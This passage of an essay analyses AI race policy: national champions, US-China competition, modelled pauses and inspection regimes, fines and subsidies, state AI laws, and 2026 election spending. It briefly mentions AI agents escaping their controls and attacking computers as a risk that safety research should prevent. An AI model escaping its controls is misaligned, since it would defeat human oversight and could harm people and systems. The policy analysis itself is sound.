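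A government could write limits into the project's charter, for example by letting private companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought doubts that such limits would hold. A company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive, but a project with enormous power keeps to its charter only as long as someone can force it to. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralising would do more harm than good. This judgement depends partly on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 percent. A reader who thinks the chance is 50 percent could accept the whole argument about power and still prefer a single project.

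Forethought has also published a case for more central control, *AGI and World Government*, which takes seriously the possibility that the first project to build AGI could grow into a world government. If so, the note argues, it would be better for the project to be run by a coalition of democratic countries, under an arrangement with a fixed end date, than by a private company. This is an argument about who should hold concentrated power if nobody can prevent it. It offers little support for a national champion, which is private and belongs to one country.

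A champion would concentrate power less than a single project, because its rivals would still exist. The more immediate danger is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the company it should regulate. The US Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has made many of the government's chip investments. According to Mint, the government's Intel stake was worth as much as $61 billion before falling to roughly $41 billion. That $20 billion drop is more than 1,300 times CAISI's annual budget. If the department held shares in a lab, it would have the same conflict of interest as donors who own Anthropic stock.

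The government also has reason to want an honest test, since it would have to deal with any disaster and voters would blame it. But if the champion's models ran military systems and tax offices, officials would find it hard to withhold the next payment, and the company would gain leverage over the government.

Critics of AI regulation also warn, as Fudenberg and Koh note, that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The Civitas Institute, an American think tank, argues that the public is left with a stagnant market whether mergers or regulations keep newcomers out. It has more confidence in customers, who can choose safer products if labs have to disclose their risks. But customers have much less reason to pay for other people's safety than for their own.

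Forethought suggests ways to stop a leading developer from becoming too powerful, and a government could attach them to a subsidy. One would require the leader to sell other labs models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. This conflicts with the reason for creating a champion, which is that a developer in Jensen and colleagues' model becomes careful once its rivals can't catch up. If β is 0.5, a rival with a tenth of the champion's compute has about a third of its performance and a 24 percent chance of winning. Keeping rivals that close would limit the champion's power but still give it a reason to cut corners.

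## Competition between states

Even a government that controlled every lab in its own country would still have foreign rivals. For American labs, the rival that matters most is China. Many people think this rivalry defeats any attempt to slow development down, however much money stands behind it:

1. The rival is close, so even a short delay could cost the lead.
2. Arriving first is decisive, because the winner gains power that the loser can't recover.
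3. The rival would not slow down in return.
4. Nobody could check whether it had slowed down, even if it promised to.

Therefore a country that slows its labs for the sake of safety hands the future to its rival.

Each premise is uncertain, and the conclusion applies only to slowing AI development. A government can fund a great deal of safety research without delaying any models.

### How close China is

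Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that America leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies races between countries using an AI Futures Project scenario in which the leading country is four to eight months ahead. Both are judgements rather than measurements, but they fit oiip's claim that open-source models are only months behind, since Chinese developers make many of the most used ones.

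Comparisons of released models miss the models that each side keeps private. While Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, a comparison of public models would have understated America's lead by up to four months. Chinese labs may hold models back too. Such comparisons are also a poor measure of how many copies of a model a country can run, or how fast its researchers would progress if they had nothing to copy.

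The gap in chips looks wider. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier product, and they have ordered few of them. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the limits again, including on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries. Bessent has an incentive to say that his government's restrictions are working. But if he is right, China probably keeps up partly by copying, which makes it easier to approach the leader than to overtake it.

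### What coming first is worth

A small lead could become decisive if AI speeds up AI research, or if one country could use its models to disable another's data centres. Bessent claims only that a technological lead is America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That is a reason to stay ahead, but it doesn't mean falling behind for a few months would be decisive.

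The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union but could not turn that lead into lasting control. AI may be different because it can help build better AI, while a bomb can't help design the next bomb. In Gan's model, which includes this effect, a country that secretly advances during its rival's three-year pause overtakes the rival. But the rival still finishes first, a few months after it restarts, because the cheater can no longer copy its ideas and does its own research at only about 13 percent of the rival's pace. The cheater's temporary lead matters only if the cheater can use it to do something irreversible.

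The wartime bomb project also shows how rivalry can reduce caution. According to Emery and colleagues, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team did enough work to show that this was improbable, but the project did not wait as Teller wanted, partly because of uncertainty about Germany's progress. The project kept taking unnecessary risks after it had become apparent that Germany would lose.

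### Research travels, restraint doesn't

If an American researcher publishes a way to stop AI agents from escaping their controls, a Chinese lab can use it too. America loses nothing and becomes safer, because an escaped Chinese agent could attack American computers. But if America stops training new models for six months, only America is set back, because China can carry on.

In Gan's simulations, the leader starts six months ahead and the follower races throughout. If the leader races too, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader instead raises the safety share of its compute from 5 to 25 percent, using chips that would otherwise serve customers, the chance falls to 57 percent and the leader keeps its whole lead.

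That result assumes that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because it can then defend the others. If each country's danger instead continues until its own takeoff is over, the extra safety compute barely helps, and the chance of catastrophe stays at 99 percent. The leader then needs the follower to be safe as well:

| What the leader does | Catastrophe if the follower relies on its own safety research (percent) | Catastrophe if it also adopts half of the leader's safety progress (percent) |
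|---|---|---|
| Races | 99 | 94 |
| Pauses for 12 months but continues safety research | 94 | 47 |
| Develops slowly throughout, with 25 percent of compute for safety | 90 | 35 |

Publishing helps far more when the leader also slows down. A fund that pays only for open research avoids the objection about foreign rivals, but it prevents little in this harsher version of the model.

Publishing everything also helps the follower catch up on capabilities. Halving the rate at which capability findings reach the follower lets the leader pause for about 15 months instead of 12 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 29 to 18 percent, if the danger ends with the first arrival. A funder would therefore want to share safety findings abroad and keep capability findings within the country, but some research, such as training on human feedback, advances both.

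### Spending a six-month lead

Suppose country A is six months ahead of country B and wants to use some of that lead to work on safety. It would pause capability research while its safety researchers catch up, then resume. How long can it pause?

Six months seems the obvious answer, but it is right only if B makes all its own progress. If B gets most of its progress by copying A, it slows down as it approaches, because there is less left to copy. Gan gives the time B needs to catch up with a halted leader as

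ln(1 + u)/δ

where δ (delta) is the share of the remaining gap that B closes each month by copying, and u is the ratio of B's copying to its own research when A stops. If u is 3.9, so that copying supplies about 80 percent of B's progress, and δ is 13 percent, B needs 12 months. The same equations give A's lead during the pause, measured in months of progress at its old speed:

| Months since A stopped | A's remaining lead (months) |
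|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 0 |

A loses two and a half months of its lead in the first three months and less than one month of it in the last three. If A restarts after six months, its lead grows back, because B has more to copy only as the gap widens. A recovers about half of the missing lead every five months.

A can't be sure how much B copies, though. If B needed no copying to keep pace, it would catch up in six months, or in 4.4 months if it also had as much compute as A. The 12-month figure is an assumption that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, so A would be unwise to plan on it. A four-month pause keeps A ahead in all these cases. To pause for longer, A would need good information about B's chips and research. Spying or inspections might give A more time for safety than another month of lead would.

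The risk also depends on how A slows down. In Gan's simulations, if the danger ends when the first country finishes, a 12-month pause with continued safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. If A gives the idle chips to customers instead, the chance falls only to 71 percent and B gets ahead.

A rule that makes researchers use a model from some months earlier raises the chance to 87 percent. It slows A late in the takeoff, when models are most dangerous and B can catch up. This result raises a concern about Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would work similarly. Gan did not test that proposal, but a rule that lowers the risk from American labs could still raise the risk to the world if China ignored it.

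### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from both sides, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The AI terms were part of an eight-point consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and the same summit produced a $30 billion arrangement on tariffs.

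The channel needs more work before anyone can use it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government must first require its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country is one likely trigger.

In November Bessent said the governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent reported that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. Neither side put the agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese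 state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

None of this slows AI development. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, and McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the countries allow. Sceptics can fairly take this as support for their third premise. But China's refusal to slow down while America races is weak evidence of what it would do if America offered to stop. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and his government tightened its chip limits three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

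### Hidden models

Fudenberg and Koh think their model may also apply to the United States and China. In the model, the choice between racing and pacing can depend on what each side expects of the other. In one of their examples, a leader slows down and lets its rival catch up, then finds that the rival never meant to slow. The leader ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start, but a purely calculating leader would still refuse to take that loss.

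Two countries that keep to the safe pace need to deter cheating, which each does by threatening to race if it catches the other racing. Secrecy weakens this threat because a cheater keeps the lead it built in secret even after its rival responds. If a country can hide a new model from its rival for long enough, cheating becomes worthwhile and the arrangement breaks down. Secrecy makes no difference if racing is so dangerous that cheating is never worthwhile, or so safe that even full openness would not deter it.

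Money for safety research can make secrecy more tolerable. In one example using the paper's formula, profits grow at rate 2 with a country's own capability and shrink at rate 1 with its rival's, the discount rate is 3 and the hazard is 0.6. Speeding up safety research from 50 to 60 percent of full development speed then roughly triples the longest delay at which both countries still keep to the safe pace. Each country gives up less speed by keeping to that pace, so it has less to gain by secretly exceeding it.

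However, openness can backfire. Emery and colleagues find that countries tend to compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners to win when they learn they are nearly level. Overall, openness lowers the risk unless a tiny lead is enough to win the race. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper on how governments could restrain AI, suggests starting with modest exchanges of information, such as the locations of large data centres and updates on unreleased models. It adds that this information would also help governments judge when they needed to stop.

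### Why a pause gets harder to keep

The AI Futures Project has a much more ambitious plan, in which the United States and China pause together from 2035 to 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and labs train models only where inspectors can watch.

The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer than a pause by the leader alone. In Gan's simulations, a joint pause of 12 months leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, barely better than the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. But a leader can't pause alone for longer than that without losing its lead. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7 percent, and one of 36 months lowers it to about 2 percent. These figures again depend on the danger ending when the first country finishes. If the danger continues after that, the 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent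 chance of catastrophe.

Countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more compute. It catches up with the paused leader sooner, which leaves inspectors less time to find it.

Gan illustrates this with made-up values for how much each outcome is worth to a country. A joint pause is worth 2.5, a race is worth 1.0, and cheating with a secret project is worth 3.2 if it isn't stopped. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts its own work and both are back in a race worth 1.0. Cheating is therefore no better than pausing once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Most secret projects would still succeed at that level of inspection, but neither country would expect to gain by starting one.

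As the time to catch up shrinks, keeping the chance at 32 percent takes more inspection, which each country has to pay for:

| Month of the pause | Time a secret project by the follower needs to catch up (months) | Value of the pause after paying for inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Both countries would rather race once the value drops below 1.0, which happens just before month 19. If inspection cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to start. A two-month delay in responding to cheating ends the pause in month 11. A verified promise to do equal amounts of safety research extends it to month 25, because a safer pause is worth more to both sides. A five-year pause would need much better terms than any of these.

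The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, and some reasonable choices give much worse results. With the risks from his own simulations, racing is so dangerous at first that a country would rather let a cheater go ahead than start racing again. The agreement then works only from about month 6 to month 10. Gan also counts inspection only as an expense, but governments may worry more that foreign inspectors in their data centres would learn military secrets. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, think this problem is a main reason arms control is rare.

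The fourth premise, that nobody could check, is too strong, because inspectors can count chips and data centres. A more accurate premise is that checking gets harder the longer a pause lasts and is hardest between countries with equal compute.

### The China argument as a lobbying tool

Critics also object that AI companies invoke China to avoid regulation at home. A company sounds more patriotic and less selfish if it says a rule would help Beijing than if it says the same rule would lose it customers. Fudenberg and Koh list the investor Marc Andreessen among those who have argued that rivals would press ahead if somebody slowed down. Andreessen has money at stake because his firm invests in AI companies.

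A company with an interest in avoiding regulation can still be right about China, but the argument is stronger against some rules than others. It has some force against a long pause that binds only American labs. It has much less against 30 days of testing before a release, because a country several months ahead would still be ahead afterwards. Competition with China is also a reason to adopt some rules. Better protection against theft would make American models harder to copy, and Triolo says the new channel with Beijing requires compulsory incident reports. A company that cites China against those rules too is probably thinking of its own costs.

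The critics' claim fits some companies better than others. Amodei shares the fear of China but wants a law that would slow his own lab, Anthropic. Anthropic also used part of its latest delay to protect its next model from theft, as a company worried about foreign rivals would. Still, the fear of China gives Anthropic a public-spirited reason to stay ahead of everyone else.

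## Paying for rules instead of research

A rule that applies to every lab slows them all, so none falls behind by being careful. Some people therefore think that spending money to help create and enforce such a rule eases the race more than funding research does.

In Gan's model, a moderate rule limiting every lab's capability research to 10 percent of its compute would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 52 percent. The chance would be about the same if labs kept racing but put five times as much of their compute into safety research. A limit of 5 percent on capability research would lower the chance to 40 percent.

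A rule could also limit danger directly. The AI Futures Project describes a system in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps that risk. The group judged that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan's model uses that estimate as an input, so its results can't be used to confirm the estimate.

### What the money would buy

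Before a rule exists, funders can pay people to design it and campaign for it. A limit on capability research, for example, is hard to define. Training on human feedback makes a model both safer and more useful, so a lab could call it safety research and stay under the limit while advancing its capabilities faster. Policy researchers can look for definitions that are harder to exploit, and campaigners can try to persuade legislators to adopt them.

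Once a rule exists, most of the cost is enforcement. If all the other labs obey, a lab that cheats in secret still improves its odds in the race, so inspectors have to see how each lab uses its chips. If an inspector cost $1 million a year, roughly what a researcher costs at Resolution, placing 100 at each of six labs would cost $600 million a year. That is 40 times CAISI's budget but only 1.2 percent of the hypothetical fund's.

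Finding the people would be harder. Six hundred inspectors would equal the number of technical safety jobs in the 2025 count, though accountants and data centre engineers could do some of the work. Taxpayers wouldn't have to pay the inspectors forever, because a government can charge the companies it regulates. American drug companies, for example, pay fees that cover much of the cost of reviewing new drugs. A donor's money might therefore matter most at the start, for passing the rule and training the first inspectors.

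### Fines and subsidies

A government can make safety cheaper with a subsidy or make accidents more expensive with a fine. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice damages the agency's reputation. The agencies can pay for extra safety training, or the provider can do training that helps all of them.

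The provider has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model. But it bargains over the fee with each agency and keeps only part of the benefit, so it may invest less than the agencies together would be willing to pay for.

The amount of safety training each agency wants in the model is

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where b is the cost of accidents when the model has little safety training, λ (lambda) is the price of a unit of training, A is how strongly the agency's profits depend on its costs, and β is how quickly accidents fall as training increases. If β is 1, a fine that doubles b and a subsidy that halves λ both increase training by 41 percent. They differ in who pays:

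| | No intervention | Fine | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of training | 100 | 141 | 141 |
| Agency pays for training (dollars) | 100 | 141 | 71 |
| Public pays for training (dollars) | 0 | 0 | 71 |

The subsidy costs the public $71 but adds only $41 of training, because the rest replaces money the agency was already spending. The fine needs public money only for enforcement. But under it the agency pays more for training and more for the accidents that still happen, so it may decide not to use AI at all. Tsoy finds that compulsory audits can likewise raise safety investment without a subsidy, but they also cut profits and may slow adoption, and very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market.

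A weak audit may achieve little. If it makes the provider do more training, the agencies cut their own training by an equivalent amount, so total safety rises only after the agencies have stopped training altogether.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and assumes perfect enforcement. Its main version has only one provider, so it doesn't include a race between labs. Fines for accidents would work less well against catastrophes, because a company that caused one might not survive to pay. The penalty would have to come before an accident, when a lab broke a safety rule.

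*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which developers, rather than a government, punish and reward one another. A careful developer can give up some of its own speed either to slow a careless rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or to speed up another careful developer, for example by sharing staff.

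Punishment reduces careless development even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. A reward has to speed up the recipient more than it slows the giver. If carelessness makes a developer 50 percent faster, careful developers prevail only when the chance of a setback is above 78 percent. A reward that adds as much speed as it takes from the giver leaves that threshold unchanged, but one that adds twice as much can lower it to 44 percent.

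Penalties do harm when the risk is low, because they slow development that is worth the risk. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties once the danger is clearly high. But their rewards work by speeding up careful developers, which is bad if speed itself is dangerous.

### The White House Accord and the state laws

California, Illinois and New York have passed laws on frontier AI. The table compares the California and New York laws with the White House Accord:

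| Measure | Who must comply | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, voluntarily | Safety controls and audits | None |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties falling on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
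| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish information on safeguards, report safety incidents | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

None of the three limits how fast a lab can develop AI.

The accord has four layers. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and a team to make sure the controls work. It also appoints an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies don't have to publish what the auditors find.

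In Gan's model, racing would keep the chance of catastrophe above 50 percent even if the audits led every lab to raise its safety share to 25 percent. The signatories say it may eventually make sense to put the four layers into law. That would make the audits compulsory but wouldn't slow the labs down. A voluntary promise to go slower wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Gan's model doesn't measure how well audits work, so an auditor who persuaded a board to hold back a dangerous AI system could achieve more than these figures suggest.

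California's law makes a lab's promises enforceable, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) gives this approach some support. In the models it reviews, penalties that apply only to developers who made a voluntary commitment reduce unsafe development without slowing low-risk work. But labs can change their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and California lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes and explains the change.

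A $1 million fine may be enough to make a lab file a report, but it couldn't enforce a limit on capability research. Suppose a rule let each lab use at most 10 percent of its compute for that research. By a rough calculation from Gan's model, a lab that secretly gained a month on its rivals would raise its expected payoff by about 1 percent. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is about $15 billion. If inspectors caught one cheat in three, the fine would have to be more than $45 billion to deter cheating. An order to stop training until the other labs caught up might work better, because it would take away the head start.

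### Money in the 2026 elections

Anyone who pays for a campaign for strict rules must expect others to pay for a campaign against them. In the 2026 midterm elections, the two sides spent mainly through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for the two main networks:

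| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending (million dollars) | At least 54 | Over 63 (its own figure) |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's donors included the Brockmans, who gave $25 million, and Andreessen's venture capital firm, a large investor in OpenAI. *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) links the firm to another $100 million. Public First's network had received $20 million from Anthropic by June and millions more from undisclosed donors. Anthropic, a leading lab, therefore pays for much of the campaign for stricter rules, and it has its own commercial interest in what those rules require.

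*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates who favour regulation. The figure includes Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers, which has raised $11.7 million. Public First later claimed that it alone had spent more than $48 million, so the two counts must use different dates or definitions.

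Lab employees also gave directly to candidates. By the end of March, Anthropic's staff had given more than $880,000 and OpenAI's more than $300,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. These sums are small, but a campaign can spend them as it likes, including on staff.

Most of the super PAC money went into the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one congressional race in Manhattan. A week before the November vote, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to close general election races.

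Alex Bores, who co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Manhattan race. NDTV Profit reports that he lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes an early advertisement against Bores that warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", and suggests that the attacks had mostly made him better known. Nobody can tell from one race how he would have done without the money. The fight also lost Leading the Future a second gift of $25 million, which Brockman had planned but withdrew after OpenAI's staff objected.

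According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), voters' opposition to AI data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress in November. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. In South Carolina, the industry's side spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost a seat that Republicans had expected to hold. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel, an architect of the state's AI law, won after Public First's network spent $600,000 against his opponent.

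These results don't show that money for or against regulation decided any race. Leading the Future won more often partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looked only at competitive races and found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first 12 called. However, most of the money in those races came from the crypto industry, and Democrats did well across the country. In Texas, Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans, who lost nearly every statewide race (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

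Public opinion may matter more to legislators than advertisements do. Two thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. A candidate who wins with a group's help also may not support its positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

The hypothetical fund could match Leading the Future's spending with about 0.1 percent of one year's budget. But Leicht argues in *The Flood* that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, and that giving them too much money would attract suspicion and mobilise opponents. He wants donors to build a wider range of organisations first. The money would also have to come from donors who can legally spend it on politics.

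### What charities and labs may legally do

American charities can't support or oppose candidates. Private foundations also can't pay for lobbying on particular bills, with few exceptions. Other charities can do some lobbying, but those that use the standard spending test are limited to $1 million a year, however large they are. A grantmaker with billions of dollars in a charitable foundation therefore can't simply spend that money on a campaign for a law.

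Charities can still pay for nonpartisan research, draft technical standards and train inspectors. Large-scale lobbying requires a different kind of nonprofit, whose donors get no tax deduction. Anthropic gave to one linked to Public First on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. The company has also ruled out using its Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying. Most of the money that Anthropic and its staff have promised to charity could therefore more easily help design or enforce rules than get them passed.

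Labs face a different legal problem if they try to agree on a slower pace themselves. Some agreements between rivals, such as fixing prices, are illegal under competition law regardless of the reason. An agreement to delay new models might look like an agreement to restrict output. Even the accord's plan for regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm that Gan cites.

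Agreements on safety standards have a better chance. Under a federal law on joint research, US Justice Department guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint ventures and standards work, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks this supports treating safety and research-pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless. If Congress itself limited the pace of research, the labs wouldn't need a private agreement.

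### Getting a rule through Congress

The November results made Congress more open to regulation, but a bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump can veto it. Opponents have to block it at only one of these stages, so the same amount of money may do more to stop a law than to pass one.

The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that would give CAISI $100 million a year, offers one possible compromise. According to Leicht, it would adopt a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI and make them easier to enforce. In return, it would override many state AI laws, as the industry has long wanted. Every lab in the country would then have the same duties, but states would have less power to go further if Congress did too little. If the federal version copied the state laws' reporting duties without limiting how fast labs could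 develop AI, labs would gain as much from racing as they do now.

Dario Amodei's proposal that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for capability research is closer to a common rule on speed. Congress could add this wait to the reporting duties, but that would mean asking an administration that dislikes slowing innovation to accept a deliberate delay.

### The case against a common rule

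A rule that slows every lab also delays any benefits from their models. Without a limit on delay, Gan's common rule lengthens the takeoff period by 51 months. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a delay that long would mean about 2.5 million more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill everyone alive, the rule would need to lower its probability by only about 0.03 percentage points to save as many people. Someone who believes Gan's figures would easily accept the delay, but someone who thinks the danger is tiny, or that slowing down wouldn't reduce it, could reasonably refuse.

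Han and colleagues' race model in *To regulate or not* assumes the same 50 percent speed advantage. They find that regulation helps only when the chance of a setback is between 33 and 78 percent. Developers are careful anyway when the chance is higher, and a rule reduces the total benefit when it is lower. But a setback in the model only deprives developers of what they would have earned. If it could also kill people outside the industry, a much smaller chance would justify a rule.

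Rules can also protect the companies that already lead. Han notes that heavy regulation is harder on start-ups than on large firms. California reduces this problem by placing most duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue, though small labs with powerful models then face lighter duties. Limiting the share of compute each lab can spend on research would also favor the leaders, because the lab with the most chips could still do the most research, and a smaller rival could no longer catch up by devoting a larger share of its compute to it.
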